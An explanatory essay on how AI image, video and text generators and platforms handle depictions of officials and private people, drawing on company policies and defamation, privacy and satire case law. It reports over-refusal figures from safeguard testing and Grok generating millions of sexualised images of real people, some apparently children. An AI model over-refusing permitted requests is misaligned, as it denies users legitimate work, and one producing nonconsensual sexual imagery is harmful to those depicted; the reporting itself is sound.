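# How generative models should treat depictions of sitting officials and private people

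## The question, the kinds of people and who makes the rules

Generative models are AI systems that produce images, video, audio or text from a user's instructions. When the instructions concern an identifiable real person, whatever the model produces about that person, in any medium, is a depiction. The companies that build the models have to decide which depictions to allow, as do the social media platforms that carry them and, increasingly, legislatures and courts. Requests for depictions are a small share of the total but still numerous. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests to an early version of its DALL·E 3 image generator and found public figures in about 3,500 images, according to the model's safety report, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

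A user might ask an image model for five pictures of a person asleep at their desk, naming in turn the president, the challenger in the next election, a town councillor, a famous singer and the user's own neighbour. The picture of the president comments on how someone does a public job. The challenger does not have that job yet, but voters are about to decide whether to give it to them. The councillor has real power over a few thousand people but is unknown to everyone else. The singer is famous but holds no office. The neighbour has neither fame nor office, and could suffer real harm if an employer mistook the picture for a photograph.

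The five requests also differ technically. An image model learns faces from its training data, so it can often draw a president from the name alone. The neighbour is probably not in that data, so the user would have to upload a photograph. Even fairly prominent politicians can fall in between. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six generators for pictures of fifteen well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reported that two of the generators, Grok and Meta AI, tried to depict Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, but the results did not look like him. A developer can therefore control depictions of famous people partly by name, while protecting private people depends mostly on how the system handles uploaded photographs.

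### The kinds of person

A sitting official is a person who currently holds public office, elected or appointed. An incumbent is a sitting official considered in relation to the next election. A candidate is seeking election and may already hold office, so a president running for re-election is both an incumbent and a candidate. A public figure is a widely known person, in office or not. A private person holds no public office and has not chosen a public role. Courts and companies define "public figure" differently.

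Social media platforms have published fairly detailed definitions of public figures because their harassment rules depend on who counts as one. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, counts state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. Town councillors are not on the list, though an earlier rule included them. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), a set of slides from an internal policy meeting, shows that the earlier rule covered anyone elected or assigned to a government position through a political process, and anyone with 100,000 followers. Staff noted that nobody had documented a reason for the 100,000 figure. They proposed raising it to a million and limiting the political category to heads of state and members of government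 or legislatures at state level and above, which is close to Meta's current policy.

The councillor thus went from public figure to private adult with no change in the job. Unlike public figures, private adults who report a post themselves can have Meta remove negative claims about their character or ability, as well as unwanted manipulated imagery of them. As the policy is worded, a councillor with few followers could ask Meta to take down a resident's post calling them useless at their job, but a state legislator could not.

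Several other people fit the categories badly:

- A former president holds no office and may never seek one again. Fame keeps such a person a public figure under most definitions, and criticism of what they did in office is still political speech.
- A candidate who has never held office has no official conduct to criticise, only promises and a past. Facebook treated losing candidates as public figures for up to 30 days after the vote. After that, their status depended on followers and press coverage.
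- An official's child may be famous without having chosen it. Companies mostly settle this by age. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) guidelines did not recognise anyone under 18 as a public figure, and Meta gives minors extra protection whatever their status. An adult son or daughter who campaigns for a parent is harder to place.
- A private person caught up in the news is known to millions because of something that happened to them. Meta calls such people "limited scope public figures" and puts journalists and activists in the same class if that work is their main claim to fame.

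The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has considered a case involving the last class. Someone had posted a joke implying that a woman was to blame for injuries she had suffered in a violent attack. Meta classed her as a limited scope public figure and removed the post, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. When Facebook's staff proposed the class, they listed as a drawback that the company would also remove more speech about activists and journalists, some of it a legitimate part of public debate.

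OpenAI has tried to avoid sorting people into categories. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour there, explained why in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), a blog post published at the launch of a new image generator. She wrote that the company did not want to be the arbiter of who is "important enough", so it would let anyone its models can depict opt out. This spares the company an awkward judgment, but it gives a head of state the same option as a private person, who is less likely to know about it.

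### Four things a rule can depend on

A rule can depend on who is depicted, what the depiction shows them doing, how realistic it is, and when someone makes it. Most real rules combine these factors.

TikTok's 2023 guidelines depended heavily on who was shown. They barred AI-made likenesses of private people altogether but allowed public figures in, for example, artistic or educational videos, as long as the video was not an endorsement. A year later, TikTok (2024) barred likenesses of private adults only if they had not consented. According to BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes*, the company then replaced its wording on public figures with a ban on content "that's misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", which puts more weight on what the content does than on whom it shows.

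Realism matters when a company allows a drawing of something but not a photorealistic version, meaning one that could pass for a real photograph or recording. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI generally permits violence in artistic or fictional scenes but tries to prevent graphic photorealistic violence in certain contexts. Timing matters around elections. Two weeks before the US midterms of November 2026, and with that vote in mind, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer requests for images of election interference with cartoons, a practice known as stylization. The rule, described in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), depends on an image's content and realism and does not mention who appears in it.

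Each of these has its own weak point. Rules about identity need someone to decide who belongs on which list. Rules about realism rest on the idea that the harm comes from deceiving viewers, and some depictions do harm even when every viewer knows they are fake. Four requests, put to each of the five people, bring out the differences:

| Request | President | Challenger | Town councillor | Singer | Neighbour |
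|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon of the person asleep at work | | | | | |
| A realistic photo of the person's arrest | | | | | |
| A speech in the person's voice | | | | | |
| A sexual image of the person | | | | | |

The cartoon ridicules its subject, but no one takes it for a record of events. The arrest photo need not be funny or insulting, because its whole effect comes from seeming to document something that never happened. A speech can be parody or forgery, depending on the words, the label and the quality of the voice. The sexual image degrades the person depicted whether or not anyone believes it is real.

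### What each kind of model can fake

A text model can write the speech, invent a quotation or make up an allegation, but text is weak evidence on its own, and readers believe it because of where it appears. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. The operation spread as far as it did because real news outlets published the stories. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes the case and reports tests that he and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran that year. None of the six chatbots tested endorsed false claims about elections in text, but every image, video or audio tool the team then tried produced convincing fakes.

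An image can seem like evidence in itself, and it needs no translation. Jang gave that as a reason OpenAI took more care over its image policy than over other launches. Video and audio add movement and voice, which makes them the natural medium for a deepfake (a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording of a real person). OpenAI was stricter with Sora, its now-discontinued video app, than with images in ChatGPT. When CJR asked about the difference, the company cited concerns about "likeness, misuse, and deception" in hyperrealistic video and audio.

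### Who makes the rules

The developer acts first, before a depiction exists, but its rules bind only its own models. In the Tow Center test, Grok placed all fifteen people at the protest, while ChatGPT did so for about half. Some developers have little to decide. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers no models that generate images, video or audio. Of the four requests, only the wording of the speech and written versions of the other three therefore concern its model, Claude.

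Next, the platform receives the finished file, often without knowing which model made it, and decides whether to carry, label or remove it. Meta is both developer and platform, and its published rules for the two roles are not equally detailed. Bernard found that Meta's 2026 elections statement covered the labelling of AI-made content on its platforms but gave no information about safeguards in Meta AI.

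Legislatures can regulate both platforms and developers. A California bill signed in 2024 required platforms to remove deceptive altered content during elections, and the state's AI Transparency Act requires developers to attach information about origin to the images their systems generate and to offer free detection tools. Courts then decide whether a depiction wronged the person it shows and whether a law restricting depictions is compatible with free speech, so they may strike down a rule that a legislature has passed.

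### Refusals, watermarks and metadata

A system refuses when it declines a request, and over-refuses when it declines one that the company's own rules allow, such as the sleeping-president cartoon at a company that permits satire. Stricter safeguards can block more prohibited images but also increase over-refusal, as OpenAI found when it tested its 2025 image generator. The company collected thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards, and ran them through the system twice. With filters on prompts and finished images alone, 4.5 percent of results broke the rules and the system wrongly declined about 6 percent of permitted requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, the first figure fell to 2.9 percent and the second rose to about 14 percent. On prompts modelled on ordinary use, over-refusal stayed below 1 percent in both setups. The tests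 covered all of OpenAI's policies, not only those on real people, but they suggest that stricter safeguards increase over-refusal mainly for requests that come close to breaking the rules, as much political satire does.

Companies also mark what their models produce. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of which tool made the file and when. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A screenshot or a change of file format can destroy the record. A watermark is a pattern inside the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides one in the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording, where it can survive many of the changes that strip metadata. A watermark carries much less information than metadata, which is why OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using both.

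Text is harder to mark. For ChatGPT users in the European Union, OpenAI uses a secret key to slightly shift the model's random choices between possible words. A detector with the same key looks for the resulting pattern. At a setting that falsely flags 1 percent of unmarked text, and before any strengthening, the detector caught 69 percent of marked passages in Spanish and 42 percent in Romanian. OpenAI warns that, in any medium, a missing signal does not prove that AI wasn't used, and a signal does not show how much of the content AI made or whether it is accurate. For example, a marked picture of a president's arrest may be a forgery or a real news photo that someone brightened with ChatGPT.

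### From bans to selective rules

Between 2022 and 2024, the largest companies mostly tried to keep public figures out of generated images. ChatGPT rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, changing a request for the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach into one for "a political leader" doing the same. When OpenAI tried 500 machine-written prompts asking for public figures, none of the images contained one. Google did not allow such images either. OpenAI dropped its general ban in March 2025, citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses, and Google's Gemini was producing realistic images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump by that October. Since then, companies have relied more on narrower rules about content, realism and consent. The images have also become more convincing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists political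 and sexual deepfakes of real people among the things its latest generator would do better than the last one if the company did not block them.

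## Why officials get less protection than private people

Courts in the United States and Europe expect officials to put up with more than private people. They explained why in cases about an advertisement, a newspaper column and magazine articles, decades before image generators existed. A developer may set stricter rules than the law, but the judges' reasons are a good starting point for deciding whom a model may depict and how.

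### A rule made for honest mistakes

On 29 March 1960 the New York Times carried a full-page advertisement that asked for money to defend Martin Luther King Jr. in court and described how police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesting students. Some of it was wrong. The students had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee". Police had arrested King four times, not seven, and nobody had padlocked the college dining hall. L. B. Sullivan, the elected city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The advertisement did not name him, and only about 35 copies of that day's paper reached his county, but a jury awarded him $500,000.

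In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court reversed the libel award. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, started from the principle that debate about public affairs must be open and will include harsh attacks on officials. It will also include errors, because even people who argue in good faith get things wrong. He added that criticism doesn't lose its protection because it damages an official's reputation, since any effective criticism does that.

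Brennan then considered whether error and damage together were enough to remove constitutional protection. He turned to the Sedition Act of 1798, which had made it a crime to publish false and malicious writings against the government, Congress or the president. By 1964 there was a broad consensus that the act had violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Brennan concluded that a state could not use libel suits to get around the constitutional limits on its criminal law. Sullivan's award was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute.

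Alabama law let defendants avoid liability by proving that what they had published was true, but Brennan thought this defense inadequate. Critics who are right about an official may still keep quiet because their proof might fail in court or a trial would cost too much. The Court therefore required officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not mean spite, and carelessness is not enough to prove it. The Times had not checked the advertisement against articles in its own files that contradicted it, which the Court considered negligence at most.

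This rule protects AI fakes less than it might seem to. Someone who generates a photo of the president's arrest and posts it as news knows that no arrest took place, so actual malice is easy to show. A friend who believes the picture and reposts it has made the kind of honest mistake that Brennan wanted to protect. The sleeping-president cartoon is safe under *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) because nobody could reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

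### How far down the ranks the rule goes

Sullivan was an elected commissioner, and the Court did not decide how far down the government hierarchy its rule applied. Two years later it took up the case of a man named Baer, who had managed a county-owned ski area in New Hampshire. After he lost the job, a local columnist wrote that the area was doing far better under new management and asked, "What happened to all the money last year?" Baer took this as an accusation of theft, sued and won $31,500.

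The US Supreme Court's *Rosenblatt v. Baer* (1966) overturned that award too and sent the case back. Brennan wrote that "public official" covers, at a minimum, government employees who have substantial responsibility for public affairs or whom the public believes to have it. A footnote gives the example of a night watchman accused of stealing state secrets. The accusation would make him famous but not a public official, because the job itself must invite public scrutiny, apart from the current accusation. Another footnote says Baer's departure from his post before the column appeared made no difference, because people were still arguing about how he had done his job. The Court added that someone long out of office might be treated differently.

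This test groups the town councillor with the president. Meta's harassment policy, which classifies people by follower count and level of government, groups the councillor with the neighbour. Both choices can be defended, but they serve different purposes. The Court was protecting discussion of how people use public power, which a councillor has. Meta's policy protects people from abuse, and a councillor with 300 followers is about as exposed to it as anyone else.

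Justice William Douglas could find no principled way to exclude the file clerk or the typist from the rule for public officials if the aim was free discussion of public issues. But he also recalled government employees of the 1940s and 1950s who had faced false and damaging charges and, unlike elected politicians, rarely had a chance to answer them. He would have made protection depend on whether the subject was a public issue, whoever was involved.

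### Gertz and its two reasons

The Court later rejected that approach in a case brought by Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a right-wing group, falsely called Gertz a "Leninist" who had helped plan a plot to frame the officer. The editor had not checked any of these claims. Lower courts held that the story concerned a public issue and that Gertz therefore had to prove actual malice.

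The US Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974) ruled for Gertz. Justice Lewis Powell did not want judges deciding case by case which subjects matter to the public, and made the rule depend mainly on who the person was. He gave two reasons for treating private people differently:

- **Access to reply.** The first remedy for a lie is to contradict it. Officials and public figures usually have much better access to the media, so they have a more realistic chance of doing so.
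- **Voluntary exposure.** People who seek public office accept closer scrutiny as part of the bargain. Most public figures have also sought influence or attention. A private person has made no such choice. Powell considered this the more important reason.

States can let private people win defamation cases by proving some fault, such as negligence. Those who prove only that much can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish. If a local blogger carelessly reposts a fake arrest photo of a neighbour as real, the neighbour may have a case where the president would not.

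Powell divided public figures into two groups. A few are so powerful or influential that they count as public figures for all purposes. Others have entered a particular controversy and count as public figures only in relation to it. Meta's "limited scope public figures" resemble the second group, except that some of them never chose to become known. Powell thought truly involuntary public figures must be "exceedingly rare".

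Powell's account of voluntary exposure covers anyone who decides to seek office, including a challenger, but not a president's teenage child or a crime victim. A company that treats everyone with a famous name alike therefore ignores the distinction Powell cared about most.

### The European version

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both free expression and private life. Its leading case on politicians began four days after Austria's 1975 election, when Simon Wiesenthal, who investigated Nazi crimes, accused a party leader of having served in an SS brigade that had massacred civilians. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky defended the man and accused Wiesenthal of "mafia methods". The journalist Peter Michael Lingens called Kreisky's conduct "immoral" and "undignified". Kreisky prosecuted him, and the Austrian courts fined Lingens because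 he could not prove his remarks true.

In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Lingens's conviction for defaming Chancellor Bruno Kreisky violated his freedom of expression. The court said the limits of acceptable criticism are wider for a politician than for a private individual, because a politician knowingly accepts scrutiny by journalists and the public. This is close to Powell's argument about voluntary exposure. The court also said that value judgments, unlike facts, cannot be proved, so Lingens could not have met the requirement to prove that Kreisky had been undignified.

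*Sullivan* protects some false statements of fact, while *Lingens* protects harsh opinions. The judges in *Lingens* noted that nobody disputed the facts on which Lingens had based his opinions. The cartoon of the sleeping president fits *Lingens* easily, since it amounts to an opinion that the president is lazy. The photorealistic image of the arrest does not fit, because it invents the fact that viewers are supposed to judge.

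Europe also separates fame from office more sharply than the United States does. German magazines published photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco shopping, riding and tripping over an obstacle at a beach club. German courts classed her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", which meant photographers could follow her almost anywhere outside her home unless she had withdrawn to a secluded place. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated her right to private life. The judges thought the German category might suit politicians exercising official functions, but Caroline had none. They asked whether the photographs contributed to a debate of general interest, and found that pictures of her shopping did not.

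One judge, Ireneu Cabral Barreto, agreed with the result but objected that Caroline was plainly a public figure, whether or not she held office. The European Court of Human Rights moved some way towards his view in a second case, decided in 2012, about a photograph of Caroline and her husband on a skiing holiday. It accepted that the couple were public figures and that the photograph could illustrate a report on how the family was coping with the illness of Monaco's reigning prince. It also listed factors for national courts to weigh, including how well known the person is, how the publication presents them and whether they consented to the photograph. It noted that for a private person unknown to the public, a photograph may intrude more than a written article.

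A famous singer who sues for defamation in the US usually has to prove actual malice, as the president does. Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, the singer's private life gets much of the protection that the neighbour's does, unless the picture adds to a debate that matters to the public. Defamation and privacy are separate claims, so the two approaches do not flatly contradict each other, but a company that writes one global rule for "public figures" has to decide which to follow.

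### Do the reasons hold when a fake takes seconds?

Powell conceded in a footnote that a reply is a weak remedy, because the truth "rarely catches up with a lie". Generated images make replies even less effective. A president can reach millions of people within minutes but cannot answer hundreds of different fakes, and viewers know that a politician shown being arrested would deny it even if it were real. Repeating a false picture to debunk it may also show it to people who had missed it.

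Private people can reply more easily than they could in 1974, because anyone can now post a response. Few people will see it, however, and those who saw the fake may not be among them. If a fake arrest photo of the neighbour spreads around town, the neighbour has no press office and no reporter waiting for a statement. Powell argued only that officials have a better chance to reply than private people do. Easily made fakes reduce that chance for both, but probably leave the gap between them intact. The councillor is the hard case, because councillors are as exposed as other officials but have an audience not much larger than a private person's.

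The argument that officials voluntarily expose themselves to scrutiny holds up better, but it covers less than people sometimes assume. Powell wrote that the press may assume officials have accepted a greater risk of injury from falsehoods, but the rule he was defending still let officials win against knowing lies. Someone who runs for office accepts criticism, ridicule and some honest error, but it is much harder to argue that they accept invented evidence of crimes, which gives voters no information about their fitness for office.

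His claim that involuntary public figures are rare has held up least well. A stranger can now take one photograph from a school website, make its subject appear to shout abuse at a waiter, and have a million people see it by evening, though the subject never sought attention. If a company then treated the subject as famous and relaxed its protections, the attention the fake attracted would become a reason to allow it. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), where it held that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making the victim famous.

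The legal tradition strongly supports letting models criticise and mock officials, but gives weaker support to letting them make realistic false evidence about anyone. For text, the same reasons support open discussion of an official's record. The question of who is at fault when a chatbot invents an accusation needs separate treatment.

### Germany's opposite approach

Section 188 of the German Criminal Code gives people in political life, expressly including local politicians, more protection from insult and defamation than others have. It covers statements likely to make their public work significantly harder. The maximum sentence for insult under the section is three years, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany sees record number of criminal insults against politicians* (2026).

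The far-right party AfD's bill to abolish § 188 of the German criminal code, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Abschaffung des § 188 des Strafgesetzbuches* (Brandner, Fetsch and colleagues, 2026), traces the idea behind the section to a presidential decree of 1931 and dates the section's entry into the code to 1951. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a law against right-wing extremism and hate crime added insult to the section in 2021. Before that, it covered only defamation.

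The 2021 change was prompted by the murder of Walter Lübcke, who headed the regional government in Kassel and had endured months of abuse before a right-wing extremist killed him. The federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, called the extension a "direct reaction" to the murder, according to osna.fm's *Justice Minister Hubig Calls for Review of Penal Code Section*. The argument for the law is that abuse can itself shut down political debate. A councillor who resigns because strangers threaten her family can no longer be heard, and others may decide not to stand. Brennan worried that fear of lawsuits would keep citizens from speaking, whereas Germany's lawmakers were worried about officials too frightened to serve.

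Critics reply that the section protects the powerful from the people they govern. In the lecture slides *§ 188 StGB*, criminal law professor Kubiciel (2026) quotes an earlier bill in which the AfD objected that the section turns politicians into a privileged class. A paper before Bremen's state parliament (Bremische Bürgerschaft, 2026) raises a more practical objection. Prosecutors can sometimes act without a complaint from the politician if they see a special public interest and the politician does not object. This can create the impression that the state pursues criticism of its leaders especially harshly.

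The number of cases has grown quickly. Brussels Signal reports 4,792 investigations in 2025, up from 4,439 in 2024 and almost 85 percent more than in 2023. Hubig put convictions in 2024 at "well over 300", so most investigations seem not to end in one. An investigation can still frighten a critic, as Brennan said of lawsuits. One case that drew attention involved someone who called Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz", roughly "Lying Fritz". osna.fm's *Politicians Must Tolerate More* reports that Hubig, when asked about the case, said politicians must tolerate more criticism than ordinary citizens.

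Politicians from several parties now want to change § 188 of the German criminal code, which covers insults against politicians. *CDU und Grüne für Abschaffung der "Politikerbeleidigung"* (ntv, 2026) reported that the Christian Democrats and the Greens were open to abolishing the offence, while the Social Democrats warned against it. In June 2026 the justice ministers of the German states proposed a compromise that would end the special rule for top politicians and keep it for local ones, according to *Justizministerkonferenz beschließt grundlegende Reform der Politikerbeleidigung nach § 188 StGB* (Sächsisches Staatsministerium der Justiz, 2026). Their resolution, *Reform des strafrechtlichen Ehrschutzes für Personen des politischen Lebens* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2026), says that protecting local officials from verbal hostility remains an important aim. § 188 was apparently still in force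 in August, when a further motion in the Bremische Bürgerschaft called for it to be abolished completely.

Under the ministers' plan, the chancellor would have the same protection from insults as a private person, and a town councillor would have more. Powell's argument about access to reply supports this distinction, since a chancellor can answer an insult on the evening news and a councillor cannot. His argument about voluntary exposure does not support it, because both ran for office. The German debate gives developers a reason to consider threats separately from mockery. A cartoon of a councillor asleep in a meeting is political comment, but a realistic picture of her lying dead outside her house works as a threat, as it would if she were the chancellor.

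### Control over one's own likeness

Likeness laws differ from defamation law in that they cover the use of a person's face or voice even when nothing false is stated and nobody is deceived. In the United States, they are mainly state laws, known as the "right of publicity", and they developed around advertising. A singer can stop a drinks company from putting her face on a can without permission. California's statute exempts news, public affairs and political campaigns from its consent requirement, so a governor cannot use it to stop an opponent from showing his face in a campaign leaflet. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended the state's protection to voices and made some suppliers of cloning tools liable.

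The proposed NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give every person, famous or not, a national right to control highly realistic digital replicas of their face or voice. The bill exempts news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. It also exempts documentary and biographical works, unless the replica gives the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. None of these exemptions would apply to sexually explicit replicas.

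Denmark's government took a similar approach in draft copyright legislation that it published for consultation in 2025. The draft gives everyone the right to stop others from sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. It exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of the powerful, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests.

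The exemptions matter for officials because, under a pure consent rule, a president could approve flattering pictures and forbid the rest. With them, the laws mostly leave political comment alone and still protect everybody against being impersonated or used in advertising. But the exemptions are hard for an image generator to apply. A court can tell a satirical magazine from a fraudulent advertisement because it sees the finished work in its setting, while a model has only the request and perhaps an uploaded photograph. The same realistic video of a senator could be used as parody, news illustration or a scam after it leaves the system, so a developer has to guess at the use or set a rule that ignores it.

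### Where status should not matter

Sexual images are the clearest exception to the idea that officials should tolerate more than private people, because none of the reasons for giving officials less protection applies to such images. A fake nude of a senator contributes nothing to a debate about her record, and she did not consent to it by seeking office. Replying publicly does not help her much either, since the image harms her even if viewers know it is fake.

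The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes no exception for images of officials. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours. Because of the realism requirement, the criminal offence does not cover an obvious cartoon of a naked president.

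The European Union's AI Act also targets the tools. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Such a rule can prevent an image from being made, while a removal deadline starts only after someone has found the image and complained.

The need for rules of both kinds became obvious in January 2026, when users of X were asking its built-in model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. They could make the request in a reply to a woman's post, and the altered picture would appear publicly below it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The people depicted included Sweden's deputy prime minister,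 Ebba Busch, and the former US vice president Kamala Harris, as well as singers, actors and private women. X first limited the public image feature to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

The photographs were already on the platform, so it made no practical difference here whether the person shown was a deputy prime minister or a neighbour, though that distinction matters a great deal for satire. A filter that blocked a list of famous names would have protected Busch but missed most of the others.

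The abuse is also uneven among officials. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, reported more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress on websites that host them. The deepfakes depicted 26 members, 25 of them women, or about one in six women in Congress. The count may include the same image many times, but the difference between the sexes is too large for that to explain. The German argument about intimidation also has some force outside Germany, because abuse that falls almost entirely on women could discourage women in particular from seeking office.

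### When the official makes the fake

Most of the law described so far assumes that a citizen is depicting someone in power, but on 22 January 2026 the White House depicted a citizen. Federal agents had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where one of the pastors worked for the immigration service. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The White House soon posted a version in which she was sobbing and her skin appeared darker. The New York Times ran both pictures through a detection tool, which classified Noem's as authentic and the White House's as altered. A White House spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, defended the post by writing that "the memes will continue".

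Viewers had unusually good reason to believe the picture, which was not obviously a joke. It showed a real arrest with a real officer, and the government that made the arrest published it. The change was also small enough that a filter looking for invented arrests might miss it, because the arrest had happened and only the woman's face was false.

Levy Armstrong held no office, but she was not an ordinary private person under *Gertz* either. She was a well-known activist who had once run for mayor of Minneapolis, so a court would probably class her as a public figure in relation to the protest. She would then have to prove actual malice, which might be the easier part of a lawsuit because whoever altered the photograph knew it was false. She would also have to show that the picture of her crying damaged her reputation, which is less certain than that it humiliated her.

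US law also gives federal officials broad immunity from defamation suits over statements they make as part of their duties. Brennan relied on an early version of that immunity in *Sullivan*, arguing that citizens who criticise the government should have a fair equivalent. The same immunity could shield the government from a suit by a citizen whose face it had altered in an image.

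## Satire of officials in law, and what realistic imagery changes

When the White House spokesman called the altered photograph of Levy Armstrong a meme, he was in effect claiming the legal protection given to political jokes. That protection is strong, and courts in the United States and Europe have extended it to satire that was crude, unfair and meant to hurt. But most of the works they protected could not have been mistaken for a record of events, and judges often gave that as a reason for protecting them.

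### A parody advertisement and the test it produced

In November 1983, Hustler magazine printed a mock advertisement inside its front cover. Campari had been running ads in which celebrities talked about their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of the liqueur. Hustler copied the layout and added the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator. In the invented interview, Falwell recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Hustler included small print at the bottom telling readers not to take the ad seriously.

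Falwell sued, and the jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him. It still awarded him $200,000 for intentional infliction of emotional distress, half of it in punitive damages against the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt.

In *Hustler v. Falwell*, the US Supreme Court threw out the award without dissent. It held that public figures and public officials cannot win damages for emotional distress over a caricature like this one unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that a publication should be liable if it was outrageous and intended to wound. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered with a history of the political cartoon, from an early drawing of George Washington as an ass to Thomas Nast's campaign against the corrupt New York politician "Boss" Tweed. Cartoonists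 exploit physical traits and embarrassing events, often to hurt their subjects, so Falwell's rule would have exposed them to damages for their ordinary work. Rehnquist conceded that Hustler's page compared poorly with Nast's drawings, but he doubted that any principled standard could separate the two, and he thought a test of "outrageousness" would let jurors punish opinions they disliked.

Rehnquist also wrote that cartoons of Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's jutting jaw had an effect that no photographer could have achieved. By this reasoning, caricature is valuable because it distorts. But the Hustler page used Falwell's picture rather than a drawing, in the format of a real advertising campaign, and readers knew it was a joke mainly because the story was so absurd. The test is therefore whether a reasonable person could take the work as stating actual facts about its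 subject, and a realistic style is only one factor.

Satire can pass the reasonable-reader test even if it fools some people. In 1999 the Dallas Observer, a weekly newspaper, mocked a Texas judge and a district attorney for jailing a 13-year-old over a violent school essay. Its spoof reported that they had now arrested a six-year-old over a book report. Some readers believed it, and both officials sued. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper because a reasonable person who read the whole article would have noticed the clues that it was satire. The decision helps less if someone makes a ten-second video, which may have no room for such clues.

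### A painting and a town councillor

The European Court of Human Rights weighs the satirist's freedom of expression against the subject's reputation and private life, rather than applying a single test like this one. It has mostly ruled in favor of satire.

The case closest to AI imagery concerned a painting by Otto Mühl, which an artists' association exhibited in Vienna in 1998. It showed 34 people in sexual positions, including Mother Teresa, a cardinal and several politicians of the far-right Freedom Party. Mühl painted the bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads, some with black bars over the eyes. One of the politicians, a member of parliament named Meischberger, obtained an injunction against exhibiting the painting again.

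In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), four judges found that the injunction violated the association's freedom of expression, and three disagreed. The majority stressed that only the heads were photographs and that Mühl had painted unrealistic, exaggerated bodies. Everyone in the case accepted that the picture did not even suggest reality, so the majority considered it a caricature, and one that concerned Meischberger's public role more than his private life.

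An image generator can now make the bodies look as real as the heads, so the majority's main reason would not cover a photorealistic version of the same scene, but the dissenters' reasons would still apply. Judges Dean Spielmann and Sverre Jebens argued that human dignity limits artistic freedom whoever the subject is, and they objected to the use of Meischberger's photograph without his consent. They also quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who wrote that a magazine should not be able to defend a computer-made nude of a celebrity by calling it parody.

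The court's most useful case on minor officials comes from Elvas, Portugal. In September 2008 Tiago Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu, an opposition member of the municipal assembly, published three cartoons on his blog. A local painter had drawn the mayor as a donkey in a suit and a woman councillor, identified as E.G., as a bare-breasted sow in lace stockings and high heels, with naked pigs around them. E.G. complained, and a Portuguese court convicted Telo de Abreu of aggravated defamation, fined him €1,800 and ordered him to share in paying her €2,500. Its judges thought the drawings portrayed her as promiscuous and hinted at an affair with the mayor.

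The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022) found that Telo de Abreu's conviction over the cartoons had violated his freedom of expression. The judges noted that the donkey and the sow never kissed or touched, that all the pigs were naked, and that the cartoons belonged to a longer series mocking the town's leaders. They also said that anyone who holds elected office has to expect this kind of satire, which applies to a town councillor as much as to a president.

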